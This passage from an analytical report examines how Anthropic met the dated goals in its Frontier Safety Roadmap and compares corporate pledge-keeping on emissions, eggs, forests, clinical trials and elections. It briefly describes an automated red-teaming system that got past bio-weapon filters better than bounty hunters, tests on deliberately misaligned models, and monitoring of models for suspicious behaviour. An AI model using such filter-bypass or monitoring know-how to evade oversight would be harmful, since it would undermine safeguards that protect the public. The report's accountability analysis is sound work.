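| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Paused the Astra work that did not meet new controls | Followed in part |

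Some of these verdicts are debatable. xAI did offer an interpretation, but OpenAI could at least point to a phrase in its own framework. The gaps in Anthropic's ASL-3 record include filters missing from its contractor platforms for eleven months. Anthropic revised its commitment to pause before declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold, so nobody can say it broke the rule. But people who had relied on the old promise lost as much as they would have if it had.

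The table can't show how often companies follow their thresholds, because watchdogs look for violations and a company that applies its safeguards without a dispute gets little attention. OpenAI, for instance, says it strengthened its safeguards in 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology.

The two rules that companies at least partly followed were ones they could act on quickly. Anthropic had its ASL-3 filters nearly ready, and OpenAI could build enough of its new controls for Astra within weeks. But nobody knew how to build the security that Anthropic's next level seemed to require, and Anthropic gave up that promise before it fell due. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the cost argument is right.

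In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is at most a mild exception, since the delay was short and most of the computing power went to other models. Anthropic initially said its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it paused the general release of its new advanced models, even though it had already dropped the promise that might have required the pause.

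## How has Anthropic done against its own published safety roadmap?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and began publishing dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 19 October, it had closed seven of them. Anthropic says it achieved six of the seven, but it clearly achieved three under their original wording and deadlines.

The roadmap is probably the fullest public record of dated safety goals from an AI company. When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it significantly, it archives the old text with the target date and, often, how confident it was of success. It also logs changes, with twelve entries between 2 April and 19 October and no more by 24 November. Readers can therefore compare the verdict on each goal with the original promise on one website. By contrast, they had to piece together OpenAI's promise of a research intern from a livestream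 and a magazine interview.

The public version leaves out some details that might help attackers or reveal valuable technology. Anthropic gives the complete text to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The goals and their outcomes

The first roadmap, dated 19 February 2026, had eight goals. Anthropic closed five of these by 19 October, along with two that it added in April.

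| Goal | Set | First target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | February | 1 April | High | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks globally | February | 1 July | None | Published on 10 June |
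| Keep Claude's constitution current, check training data against it and assess the model's alignment | February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | April | 15 May | None | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
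| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | April | 30 September | None | Prototype built and renamed |

The other three February goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates possible cyberattacks with little or no human help, at first on only some of its products. By the same date, it wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

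The last open goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October, Anthropic added goals to the list for the physical security of its datacentres and for platform security. These make the plan more ambitious, but anyone judging the result will need to know which items were on the list in February and which came later.

### Three documents and decisions

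Anthropic's goal of launching security projects was easy to meet, because it had to begin only one and could choose from seven named candidates or pick something else. It chose a mock secure research environment from the list and provable inference, which it hadn't listed. Anthropic announced the launch on 2 April, one day after the target. It may have met the target and announced it the next day, since the archive gives only "by April 2nd". A day makes no practical difference, but a strict count of met deadlines needs a rule for such cases.

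The data-retention report was three days early. It is an internal document, so the public can't check Anthropic's claim that it is comprehensive. In the goal's summary, Anthropic also promised new roadmap goals based on the report, but the details allowed it to announce within six weeks that it wouldn't set any. It did so on time, on 5 May, explaining that it had already begun a major project on data retention.

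Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes what seems to be the result. Many business customers want Anthropic to keep none of their data, but without records it's hard to notice a stolen password or a slow, careful attack. Under the new system, customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, and Anthropic's safeguards can still detect misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use two advanced models with no data retention.

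Anthropic did not say when this interim period would end. Its length matters, even if only some customers qualify for zero retention, because Anthropic had warned in February that offering zero retention to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. A roadmap goal with a date for ending the period would have been useful.

Anthropic met its policy goal three weeks early. The document it cited, the Advanced AI Framework, came out on 10 June, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). Anthropic didn't declare the goal complete until 8 July, a week after the target.

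The framework's content matches the goal less closely. In February, Anthropic promised proposals to manage AI risks "globally", with requirements that grow stricter as the risks increase. But it wrote the framework primarily for the US federal government and limited it to what governments should do in the near term (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire independent evaluators. Anthropic also set out ways for a government to block or deter dangerous releases.

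That is a substantial proposal, and other countries could adapt much of it. Since Anthropic never defined what a global plan had to contain, it seems fair to count the goal as met. When Mowshowitz reviewed the February roadmap, he was surprised that the company didn't already have such a plan.

### Two security projects

The mock secure environment was meant to show how Anthropic's researchers would work under extreme security, and how much it would slow them down. The security measures would include isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. In the first phase, Anthropic planned only to list what this would require and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It gave itself 43 days for this, until 15 May.

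Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, a delay of 138 days. It wanted to use the resources for its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. This may well have been the right choice, and Anthropic announced the delay in advance and gave a reason.

The delay also tests one of the roadmap's few rules about changes, which is that Anthropic will strive to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Moving people to more urgent work is different from being unable to do the job, but a company can describe almost any late project as a matter of priorities, since more people would usually have finished it sooner. Outsiders will get some evidence in July 2027, when the goal that received the extra resources is due.

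The archive also explains an apparent second delay. On 29 July, Anthropic changed the date on the main page from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. A copy of the page from June supports this, with 15 September in the goal's heading but 30 September in the log entry explaining an earlier change. Without the log, the correction would have looked like a two-week extension.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had listed the controls it needed and begun using them. It had also built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to see how much the environments reduced productivity. It had prioritized other work over physical security.

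The first phase required only the inventory and analysis. The missing physical controls were part of the wider project, so they matter less than they might seem to. Anthropic went beyond the first phase by building working prototypes. It did not say directly whether it had finished the analysis of costs and timelines, though it had studied which systems would take longest to change.

The project seems to have been useful despite the delay. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

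An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might also secretly alter or replace a model, and the answers could look normal. To address this, Anthropic wanted a prototype for provable inference, where inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The prototype would "provably" sign each output, so that anyone checking it could tell which set of model weights it came from.

By the deadline, Anthropic had a prototype that checked this on its live systems. It had also begun signing all the text its models process internally, which is more than a prototype needs to do. The signing caught one extremely rare, harmless fault.

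Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification". It said that it had always wanted high assurance that nobody had tampered with a model's output, that there are several ways to get this, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The difference could matter because a digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't by itself prove that a particular model wrote it. An attacker who controlled the signing machine could sign another model's output. Anthropic said its prototype also checks the weights, but didn't say how hard that check would be to fool.

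Anthropic still sometimes uses the old name. In November, its *Frontier Red Team* page listed a post on "progress on provable inference". This doesn't contradict the October verdict, since a prototype can be finished while research continues, but it leaves open whether the prototype meets the standard in the original wording.

Readers can easily miss these qualifications. At the top of the archived goal, Anthropic describes both projects as completed on 30 September, and the words "broadly achieved" appear only further down.

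### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wanted an internal red-teaming method that could get round its filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic finished 87 days early. It gave its automated system the same eight questions that it had given bounty hunters between 20 April and 11 September, and tested the answers against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

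Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. But even counting only those eight, if the system and the best human were equally likely to come out ahead on each question, the system would come out ahead on all of them only once in 2⁸, or 256, attempts.

It is less certain that the system beat the bounty participants' collective ability, as the goal required. Anthropic compared the best result from each side, which doesn't show how many different weaknesses each side found. If the participants found thirty weaknesses in a filter and the system found a different one that was slightly more serious, the system would win the comparison, but fixing only that one would leave the other thirty in place. The time figures aren't quite comparable either, since a bounty open for two months may attract only a few days of work.

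The comparison also covered only the biological weapons filters, although the goal mentioned chemical weapons too. Anthropic judged the submissions itself and said a more detailed account would follow. These limitations are not good reasons to reject its verdict, because the margin was large and Anthropic used the test it had set in February. The result is also the best evidence that the roadmap contains more than easy tasks.

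### The alignment goal

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and the principles Claude should follow. The roadmap's only alignment goal, due on 1 October, concerned this constitution. Anthropic had to keep the public text up to date, check a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with it, and assess Claude's behaviour systematically, drawing on interpretability. Anthropic also promised to test its arguments for Claude's alignment thoroughly, probably by seeing whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately misaligned.

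On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal without calling it met or missed. It had kept the constitution current, run the assessments and made interpretability an important part of them. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped running the training-data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. Anthropic repeated the check on another sample, with the same result.

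The check looked only for glaring problems that Claude itself could detect, and a clean sample from 2026 is weak evidence about the data Anthropic will use in 2027. Anthropic also learned in 2026 that its filters had been off on its contractor platforms for eleven months without anyone noticing. It is reasonable to stop a check that only duplicates others, but that discovery ought to make the company more reluctant to drop a second safeguard after a few months without problems.

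Anthropic had expressed high confidence that it would thoroughly test its alignment arguments, but it fell short. It had only moderate confidence in its interpretability work, which went better. The tests on misaligned models seem to have required mainly time and effort, so this shortfall is harder to excuse than a failed experiment would have been.

Anthropic had already loosened another part of the goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but changed this to within 90 days of starting to use a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. Anthropic called this a clarification. But if it changes the text in January and starts using the new model in April, it now has until July to tell the public, while the natural reading of the old wording gave it until April.

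Only the updated promise to publish the constitution remains of the goal, and it has no fixed date. Anthropic said it was considering which goals would do most for alignment and would publish more later. Until it does, alignment is the only one of the roadmap's four areas (the others are security, safeguards and policy) without its own dated goal. The planned records of AI development should help, because Anthropic intends to use them to look for concerning behaviour by models, but they don't replace testing whether its alignment assessments work.

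Retiring the goal also left a gap in the scaling policy. Version 3.4, still in force in early December, lists what Anthropic will do when its models can automate AI research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. The list includes systematic alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability and adversarial testing. But Anthropic explains in a footnote that the list only summarizes plans from elsewhere. The roadmap was the obvious place for the detailed plan, but it no longer contains one. Anthropic presumably still intends to do the assessments, though it has removed the date and description that anyone could have used to judge them.

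### A strict count and a lenient one

Under a strict count, a goal is met only if public evidence shows that Anthropic did everything in the original wording by the original deadline. Under a lenient count, a goal is met if Anthropic says it is.

| Goal | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Start security projects | Unclear, by one day | Met |
| Data-retention report | Met | Met |
| Policy proposals | Met | Met |
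| Constitution and alignment assessments | Missed | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming | Met | Met |
| Secure-environment study, first phase | Missed | Met |
| Provable inference prototype | Unclear | Met |
| **Total met** | **3 of 7** | **6 of 7** |

Three goals change category between the two counts. The strict count of goals met rises to five if we overlook the one-day uncertainty and accept the renamed prototype. The secure-environment study would still be a miss, because Anthropic moved its date by four and a half months. The alignment goal is a miss on both counts.

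Outsiders can directly check the completion of only one of the three strict successes, the policy framework. The other two depend on trusting Anthropic, because nobody outside the company can read the data-retention report and the company judged its own red-teaming results.

Anthropic's roadmap gives only weak evidence that deliverables are more likely than research to be finished on time. Three of the four deliverables were on time or within a day of it, but the fourth, an inventory with a preliminary analysis, took more than four times as long as planned. Anthropic finished the hardest research goal, an automated attack system, ahead of schedule. One possible reason is that such a system improves whenever the models behind it improve, while the inventory, though fully under Anthropic's control, needed security staff whom the company wanted for other work. OpenAI's superalignment team had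 a similar problem with computing power.

Anthropic's stated confidence levels did not predict the results well either. It was highly confident about the project launch and the data report, which both went well, but also about testing its alignment arguments, which fell short. It was only moderately confident about automated red-teaming and the use of interpretability, and both went well. With so few goals, the mismatch could easily be chance.

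### How much is an open record worth when the company grades itself?

Anthropic's own archive is the source for nearly every fault described here. The company publicly admitted that it had skipped the physical controls, done less alignment testing than it intended and stopped checking its training data. A company that cared only about its image could have called the two goals involved complete without admitting any of this, and few outsiders could have objected. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped mentioning its 2027 alignment goal.

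GovAI values the roadmap because it gives concrete steps that outsiders can follow, whereas Anthropic's old policy set broad standards for future models without explaining how the company would reach them. GovAI hoped in March 2026 that other companies would publish roadmaps too, but it also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the February version. He found some good details, but thought most of it was very general, with aspirational goals and long timelines. Because Anthropic can change the roadmap whenever it likes, he saw it as a plan whose value depends on trusting the company. He had also doubted the Risk Reports but has since become more positive about them, writing in August that Anthropic was revealing a lot of information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic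 is also open about problems in the roadmap's log, though that doesn't guarantee that its verdicts are right.

In May, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report didn't give enough evidence to show this. A reviewer of the roadmap might likewise accept Anthropic's conclusion about the red-teaming goal but ask for better evidence. The roadmap lacks this kind of outside review, and the yearly one in Anthropic's policy won't provide it because it covers only procedures.

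Self-grading may also affect which goals a company chooses. In October, Anthropic removed its automated red-teaming, provable inference and alignment goals, all of which involved research, and added two policy papers, the first due on 15 December. The second is a framework on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Anthropic promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it had decided against one, so it can miss this goal only by publishing nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) nevertheless made this goal its headline. The paper could still be valuable, but publishing it on time would be very weak evidence that Anthropic can meet a difficult deadline.

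In its next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027, Anthropic will have to discuss the alignment goal it retired. Its policy requires each report to discuss changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals", so Anthropic will also have to decide whether the alignment goal was one of those cases.

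## How often are dated pledges kept in other industries?

AI companies have set too few dated safety goals for anyone to calculate a reliable success rate. Other organisations have set thousands, and researchers and campaigners have counted how many were kept on carbon emissions, eggs, forests, plastic, medical trials and election promises. The success rates range from 6%, for a demanding pledge about chickens raised for meat, to 93%, for pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens by 2024. None of these pledges is much like a promise to solve alignment, but several are similar to AI companies' simpler promises, such as publishing a policy or a report.

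### Emissions targets for 2020

Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 of them, using data the companies had given to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures. Of these, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320.

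The success rate is 88% if we leave out the 320 companies whose targets vanished and 61% if we count them all as failures. The published version of the study, in *Nature Climate Change*, allows a better estimate. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the researchers checked 117 companies whose vanished targets concerned total emissions and found that 63% would have missed them. If the same share of all 320 missed their targets, about 118 met them, and the overall success rate is (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041, or 72%.

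Companies whose targets disappeared without a reported result therefore missed them about five times as often as companies that reported one (63% against 12%), so a tally that leaves out disappeared targets will overstate how often companies succeed. Even 72% may be too high, because the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020 and probably helped some companies meet targets they would otherwise have missed.

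In 2017, Finnair said it would reduce the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention this target, but the company had two new ones, for 2025 and 2045. OpenAI has treated its 2027 alignment goal in much the same way, although the deadline for that goal hasn't passed yet.

The companies faced few consequences for failing. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 that failed. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged the shortfall in their reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The news databases contained coverage of only three failures, all of which the companies had already admitted, and no coverage of the vanished targets. Share prices, trading volumes and environmental ratings did not react significantly.

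Announcing a new target, on the other hand, brought wide coverage, and rating agencies treated it as good news. A company could therefore gain by setting a target and lose almost nothing by missing it, which gave it a reason to set targets it didn't expect to meet. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

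Emissions targets resemble the goals in Anthropic's roadmap, because companies choose their own targets and report their own results. But they are easier to judge than most safety goals, because emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also depend less on discovery, since most companies know how to cut some of their emissions if they are willing to pay for it.

### Cage-free eggs

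Since about 2015, animal welfare groups have persuaded many food companies, restaurants and hotels to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens by a certain year. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, the groups track each pledge by looking at company reports, asking suppliers or relying on outside audits. They consider it fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free.

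By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier. Sarfas (2025) wrote in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that this record "bodes well" for the future. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all the pledges due in 2025 or earlier.

The 64% includes older pledges, which companies fulfilled more often, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 alone must be lower. Faunalytics doesn't give that rate, but it would be about 35% if there were as many older pledges as pledges due in 2025 and companies had fulfilled 93% of the older ones.

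Some of this gap will close, because the trackers also count pledges that were kept late. By February 2026, companies with a 2024 deadline had had more than a year of extra time, while those with a 2025 deadline had had about two months. But the companies that found the change easiest may also have picked the earliest dates. Many others chose 2025 because campaigners pressed them or because it had become the standard date, without working out whether they could meet it. The early success rate was therefore a poor guide to later results, even though the pledge, the industry and the trackers were the same.

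Several companies changed their cage-free egg pledges around the 2025 deadline. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Sodexo extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Unilever has said it will end its global commitment. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies have not delivered what they promised for 2025 in China.

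Others were less open. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* accuses six companies, including Unilever, of abandoning their pledges, and says that some of the six quietly removed deadlines from their websites. Chick-fil-A was more open. The Takeout's *Chick-Fil-A Swore To Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* quotes a statement in which the chain warned that its ability to meet its deadline was "uncertain", partly because of bird flu.

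Campaigners also track the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported their progress.

Much of the difference between 64% and 6% could come from the number of requirements. If a company had an independent 64% chance of meeting each of the five requirements, it would have about an 11% chance (0.64⁵) of meeting them all. In reality the requirements aren't independent, and the slower-growing breeds are the main obstacle because they cost more to raise. But the arithmetic shows why a goal with many parts usually fails when every part must be met, as Anthropic's alignment goal did.

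A cage-free pledge is fairly similar to the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In both cases, the companies know what to do and don't need a scientific breakthrough to do it. But an egg buyer depends more on its suppliers, while an AI company can write a policy by itself.

### Forests and plastic packaging

In 2010, the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry group with 400 members, resolved to help end deforestation by 2020. Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019) describes the resolution as a promise to mobilise resources in support of zero net deforestation in the members' supply chains. A company could have mobilised resources and still bought palm oil from cleared land. The Himalayan Times' *Can global corporations meet 2020 no-deforestation pledge?* (2019) adds that the pledge did not specify whether the deadline was January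 or December 2020 and let each company set its own dates. Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems "by 2027" could likewise mean the start or the end of that year.

The members missed the target. In 2019, none of the consumer goods companies that Greenpeace contacted could show that its supplies were free of deforestation, in some cases because the company didn't know where they came from. *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (FoodNavigator, 2020) reports that Nestlé had verified 85% of its key agricultural materials as deforestation-free by March 2020. Nestlé expected to pass 90% by the end of the year and moved its deadline for finishing to the end of 2022. A yes-or-no count of kept pledges would put Nestlé in the same category as a company that had done nothing.

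The forum concluded that it had relied too much on certifying individual supply chains. It started a new coalition of only 17 companies, which agreed to separate plans for each commodity and to indicators of progress. According to Global Canopy, companies also missed the prominent deforestation targets they had set for 2025.

Pledges on plastic packaging followed a similar course. In 2018, the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, launched the Global Commitment, under which hundreds of companies and governments set targets for 2025. The companies pledged to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable. The foundation collected figures from the companies each year and warned before the deadline that they would miss important targets. In 2024, Unilever replaced its promise to halve its use of new plastic by 2025 with cuts of 30% by 2026 and 40% by 2028. It also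 postponed its target for recyclable packaging to 2030 for rigid plastic and 2035 for flexible plastic. Anyone who sees only the current targets might think Unilever is on schedule.

Companies made these pledges, like industry-wide safety goals, before they could measure what they were promising. In 2010, few consumer goods companies knew which farms supplied them, just as Anthropic can't yet count a model's hidden flaws. But the consumer goods companies at least knew in principle how to trace their supplies.

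### A legal deadline for clinical trial results

US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of the trial's primary completion date. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time, and 64% in total by the time of the study.

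These rates are surprisingly low, given that the sponsor already has the data when the trial ends, the form is standard, and the law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. But when the study came out, the government had never collected a fine. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did better than those that ran few. Experienced sponsors are more likely to have staff whose job is to post results, so some of the others may have failed to comply through neglect rather than a wish to hide results.

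The pattern was similar in Europe. Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had posted results for about half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due on the EU register. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of their trials, but other sponsors had done so for only 11%.

Clinical trial reports are probably the closest equivalent of the Risk Reports and model cards that AI companies publish, because in both cases an organisation must report by a known date on tests it has already done. The findings on trial reporting suggest that outsiders should not assume such reports will arrive on time, even when a law requires them. However, a typical trial sponsor gets little public attention, whereas reporters notice when Google releases a model without a card.

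### Election pledges

Political scientists have the most careful methods for counting promises. They count a statement as a pledge only if it commits a party to a specific action or outcome and someone could later check whether it happened. They would count a promise to hire 1,000 police officers but not a promise to be tough on crime. They then classify each pledge as fully fulfilled, partly fulfilled or unfulfilled.

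A second person independently classifies a sample, because coders can disagree about what a party promised and whether it delivered. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks 80% of pledges as kept. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, a common measure of reliability, Cohen's kappa, is

(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

The coders have achieved about two-thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, which is less impressive than 90% sounds.

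*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) applied these methods to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Governing parties generally kept a substantial, and sometimes very high, share of their pledges. In Britain, where one party usually governs alone, governments at least partly kept more than 80%. Parties in coalition governments tended to keep fewer.

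Some pledges are also easy to keep because they only require a government to leave an existing policy alone. A safety roadmap can contain similar items, such as a promise to keep a document up to date. Election pledges are otherwise a fairly weak comparison for safety research, because most concern laws and spending, and voters can remove a government that breaks them. The methods for deciding what counts as a promise are more useful for AI than the success rates.

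### Quantum computers and fusion

Technical roadmaps are better comparisons for research outcomes. In a roadmap published in 2020, IBM promised quantum processors with 127 qubits (their basic units) in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. It delivered all three on time.

Those were difficult engineering projects, but qubits make frequent errors, so a larger processor isn't necessarily more useful. IBM met its target for size with the 1,121-qubit chip when size was becoming a less important measure of progress. It introduced a 133-qubit chip with much lower error rates at the same time, and built its next systems around the smaller chip.

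IBM changed its next milestone more. In 2022, it planned to release Kookaburra, a system with more than 4,000 qubits, in 2025. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM moved Kookaburra to 2026 and changed its goal to demonstrating a component for correcting errors. The change made technical sense because a useful quantum computer needs error correction. But a tracker that recorded only the name and date would show a one-year delay and omit the change of goal.

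Private fusion companies have had more trouble meeting their dates. In 2021, Helion expected its Polaris machine to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it did not do so that year. When Commonwealth Fusion Systems was founded in 2018, it planned to have its SPARC machine working by 2025. It later moved the date for producing net fusion energy to 2027. These examples are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

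These examples do show that keeping a dated pledge depends heavily on how much uncertainty remains. IBM set its early dates when it had a good idea of how to build larger chips, much as OpenAI set a date for its research intern when it was close to being able to build the system. The fusion companies' dates depended on machines nobody had built. Solving superintelligence alignment is more uncertain still, because fusion researchers can at least measure energy output, and they agree on what would count as success.

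### What did the successful pledges have in common?

| Pledge | Sample | Test of success | Result | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets for 2020 | 1,041 companies | Company reports meeting its target | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% without a result | Self-graded roadmap goals |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | Pledges worldwide | Company announces that all its eggs are cage-free | 64% by February 2026 | Publishing a safety framework |
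| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | Pledges worldwide | Company meets all five requirements | 6% by February 2026 | A safety goal with several parts |
| Deforestation by 2020 | Forum with 400 members | Zero net deforestation in supply chains | Missed | An industry-wide safety goal |
| Clinical trial results | 4,209 trials in the US register | Results posted within a year | 41% on time | Risk Reports and model cards |
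| Election pledges | Over 20,000 pledges in 12 countries | Coders judge the pledge at least partly fulfilled | High for single-party governments, often lower for coalitions | Promises about company policy |
| IBM processors, 2021–2023 | Three milestones | Number of qubits | All three on time | Research goals with a numerical target |

Ranking industries by these percentages is risky because the trackers used different tests and some allowed more time than others. Comparisons within one industry are more informative.

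Hotels give the clearest evidence on how a company's control over the work affects whether its pledges are kept. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that in several markets, rates of cage-free sourcing were about 20 to 50 percentage points lower at franchised hotels than at hotels the brand managed itself in the same region. The brand and the pledge were the same, but franchisees made more of their own purchasing decisions. Similarly, single-party governments tend to keep more of their pledges than coalition governments, in which parties share control.

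A company can also lack control because there isn't enough of something to buy. The hotel company IHG reported that 99.2% of its US hotels were in line with its egg commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China, according to LiveNews.co.nz. The gap presumably reflects supply rather than how much IHG cared about its promise. But supply can't excuse every failure in Asia. Marriott reported that 59% of the egg spending at its managed properties in Greater China was cage-free, and large buyers can encourage farmers to change by placing orders early. Anthropic also cited a lack of control when it said that it couldn't reach the highest level of security alone. The egg companies' experience suggests asking what a company did to make the missing supply available.

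Letting the public see whether a deadline was met helps, but it isn't enough. Anyone can look up whether a sponsor has posted its trial results, but most sponsors still posted them late or not at all. Visibility probably matters more when customers or reporters are interested. A company that sells eggs in supermarkets has a brand to protect, while few patients know which university ran a trial.

The effect of a penalty is hard to judge because it is rarely the only influence on a company. Ten US states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, which may explain part of the difference between American and Chinese hotels. For a company, the likely cost of missing a deadline is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The clinical trial law allowed a large penalty, but sponsors had little reason to fear it because nobody had ever paid.

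### Does tracking change behaviour?

A good record of compliance doesn't prove that the tracker caused it, because campaigners may focus on companies that were already willing to change. The best evidence comes from an experiment with clinical trials. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, randomly selected 190 of 379 trials with missing results and emailed the people responsible for them to remind them of the law. After six months, 24% of the selected trials had results on the register, compared with 14% of the others.

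The ten-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, so the reminders probably worked, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They also cost very little. But three-quarters of the trials still had no results on the register, which suggests that forgetting was only a small part of the problem.

The evidence for public naming is weaker. In 2018, Goldacre's group launched a website that lists every overdue US trial with its sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found no improvement in compliance after July 2018, but they had no comparison group, so reporting might have become worse without the website. British universities did improve after a parliamentary committee used figures from a similar European tracker to press them for results.

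The best study of cage-free egg pledges, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, measures the effect of the pledges but not of tracking them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared 44 countries over 13 years, adjusting for cage-free laws and bird flu. It used the timing of pressure campaigns to check whether changes in housing were causing the pledges instead of the reverse. Each additional pledge in a country was associated with a 0.035 percentage point increase in the share of hens living outside cages (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06), so a hundred pledges would correspond to about 3.5 points.

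That is good evidence that the pledges weren't empty, though other differences between countries could explain some of the result. It doesn't show whether companies would have kept fewer pledges if campaigners had stopped checking. Faunalytics argues that researchers would need a shared database of which companies campaigners approached, when, and with what tactics to find out.

Since 2014, Global Canopy has ranked the companies with the most influence on deforestation. In its *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026), 168 of the 500 companies had no deforestation commitment for any commodity. Of those, 24 had published none in the 12 years since the ranking began, despite public criticism.

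The tracker was still useful for detecting changes. It showed that 14 companies had weakened or dropped commitments or withdrawn from certification in the latest year. One was Nike, which removed pulp and paper from its public sustainability reporting, according to Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains*. Few members of the public would have noticed the omission.

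A coming law seems to have influenced some companies more than the ranking did. The EU plans to require companies to show that certain goods they import or export don't come from deforested land. In 2025, before the law applied, 45 companies cited it as a reason for work on tracing their supplies. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies were describing their own motives and Global Canopy supports the law. But companies have good reason to prepare, since one that can't trace its goods might be unable to sell them in Europe.

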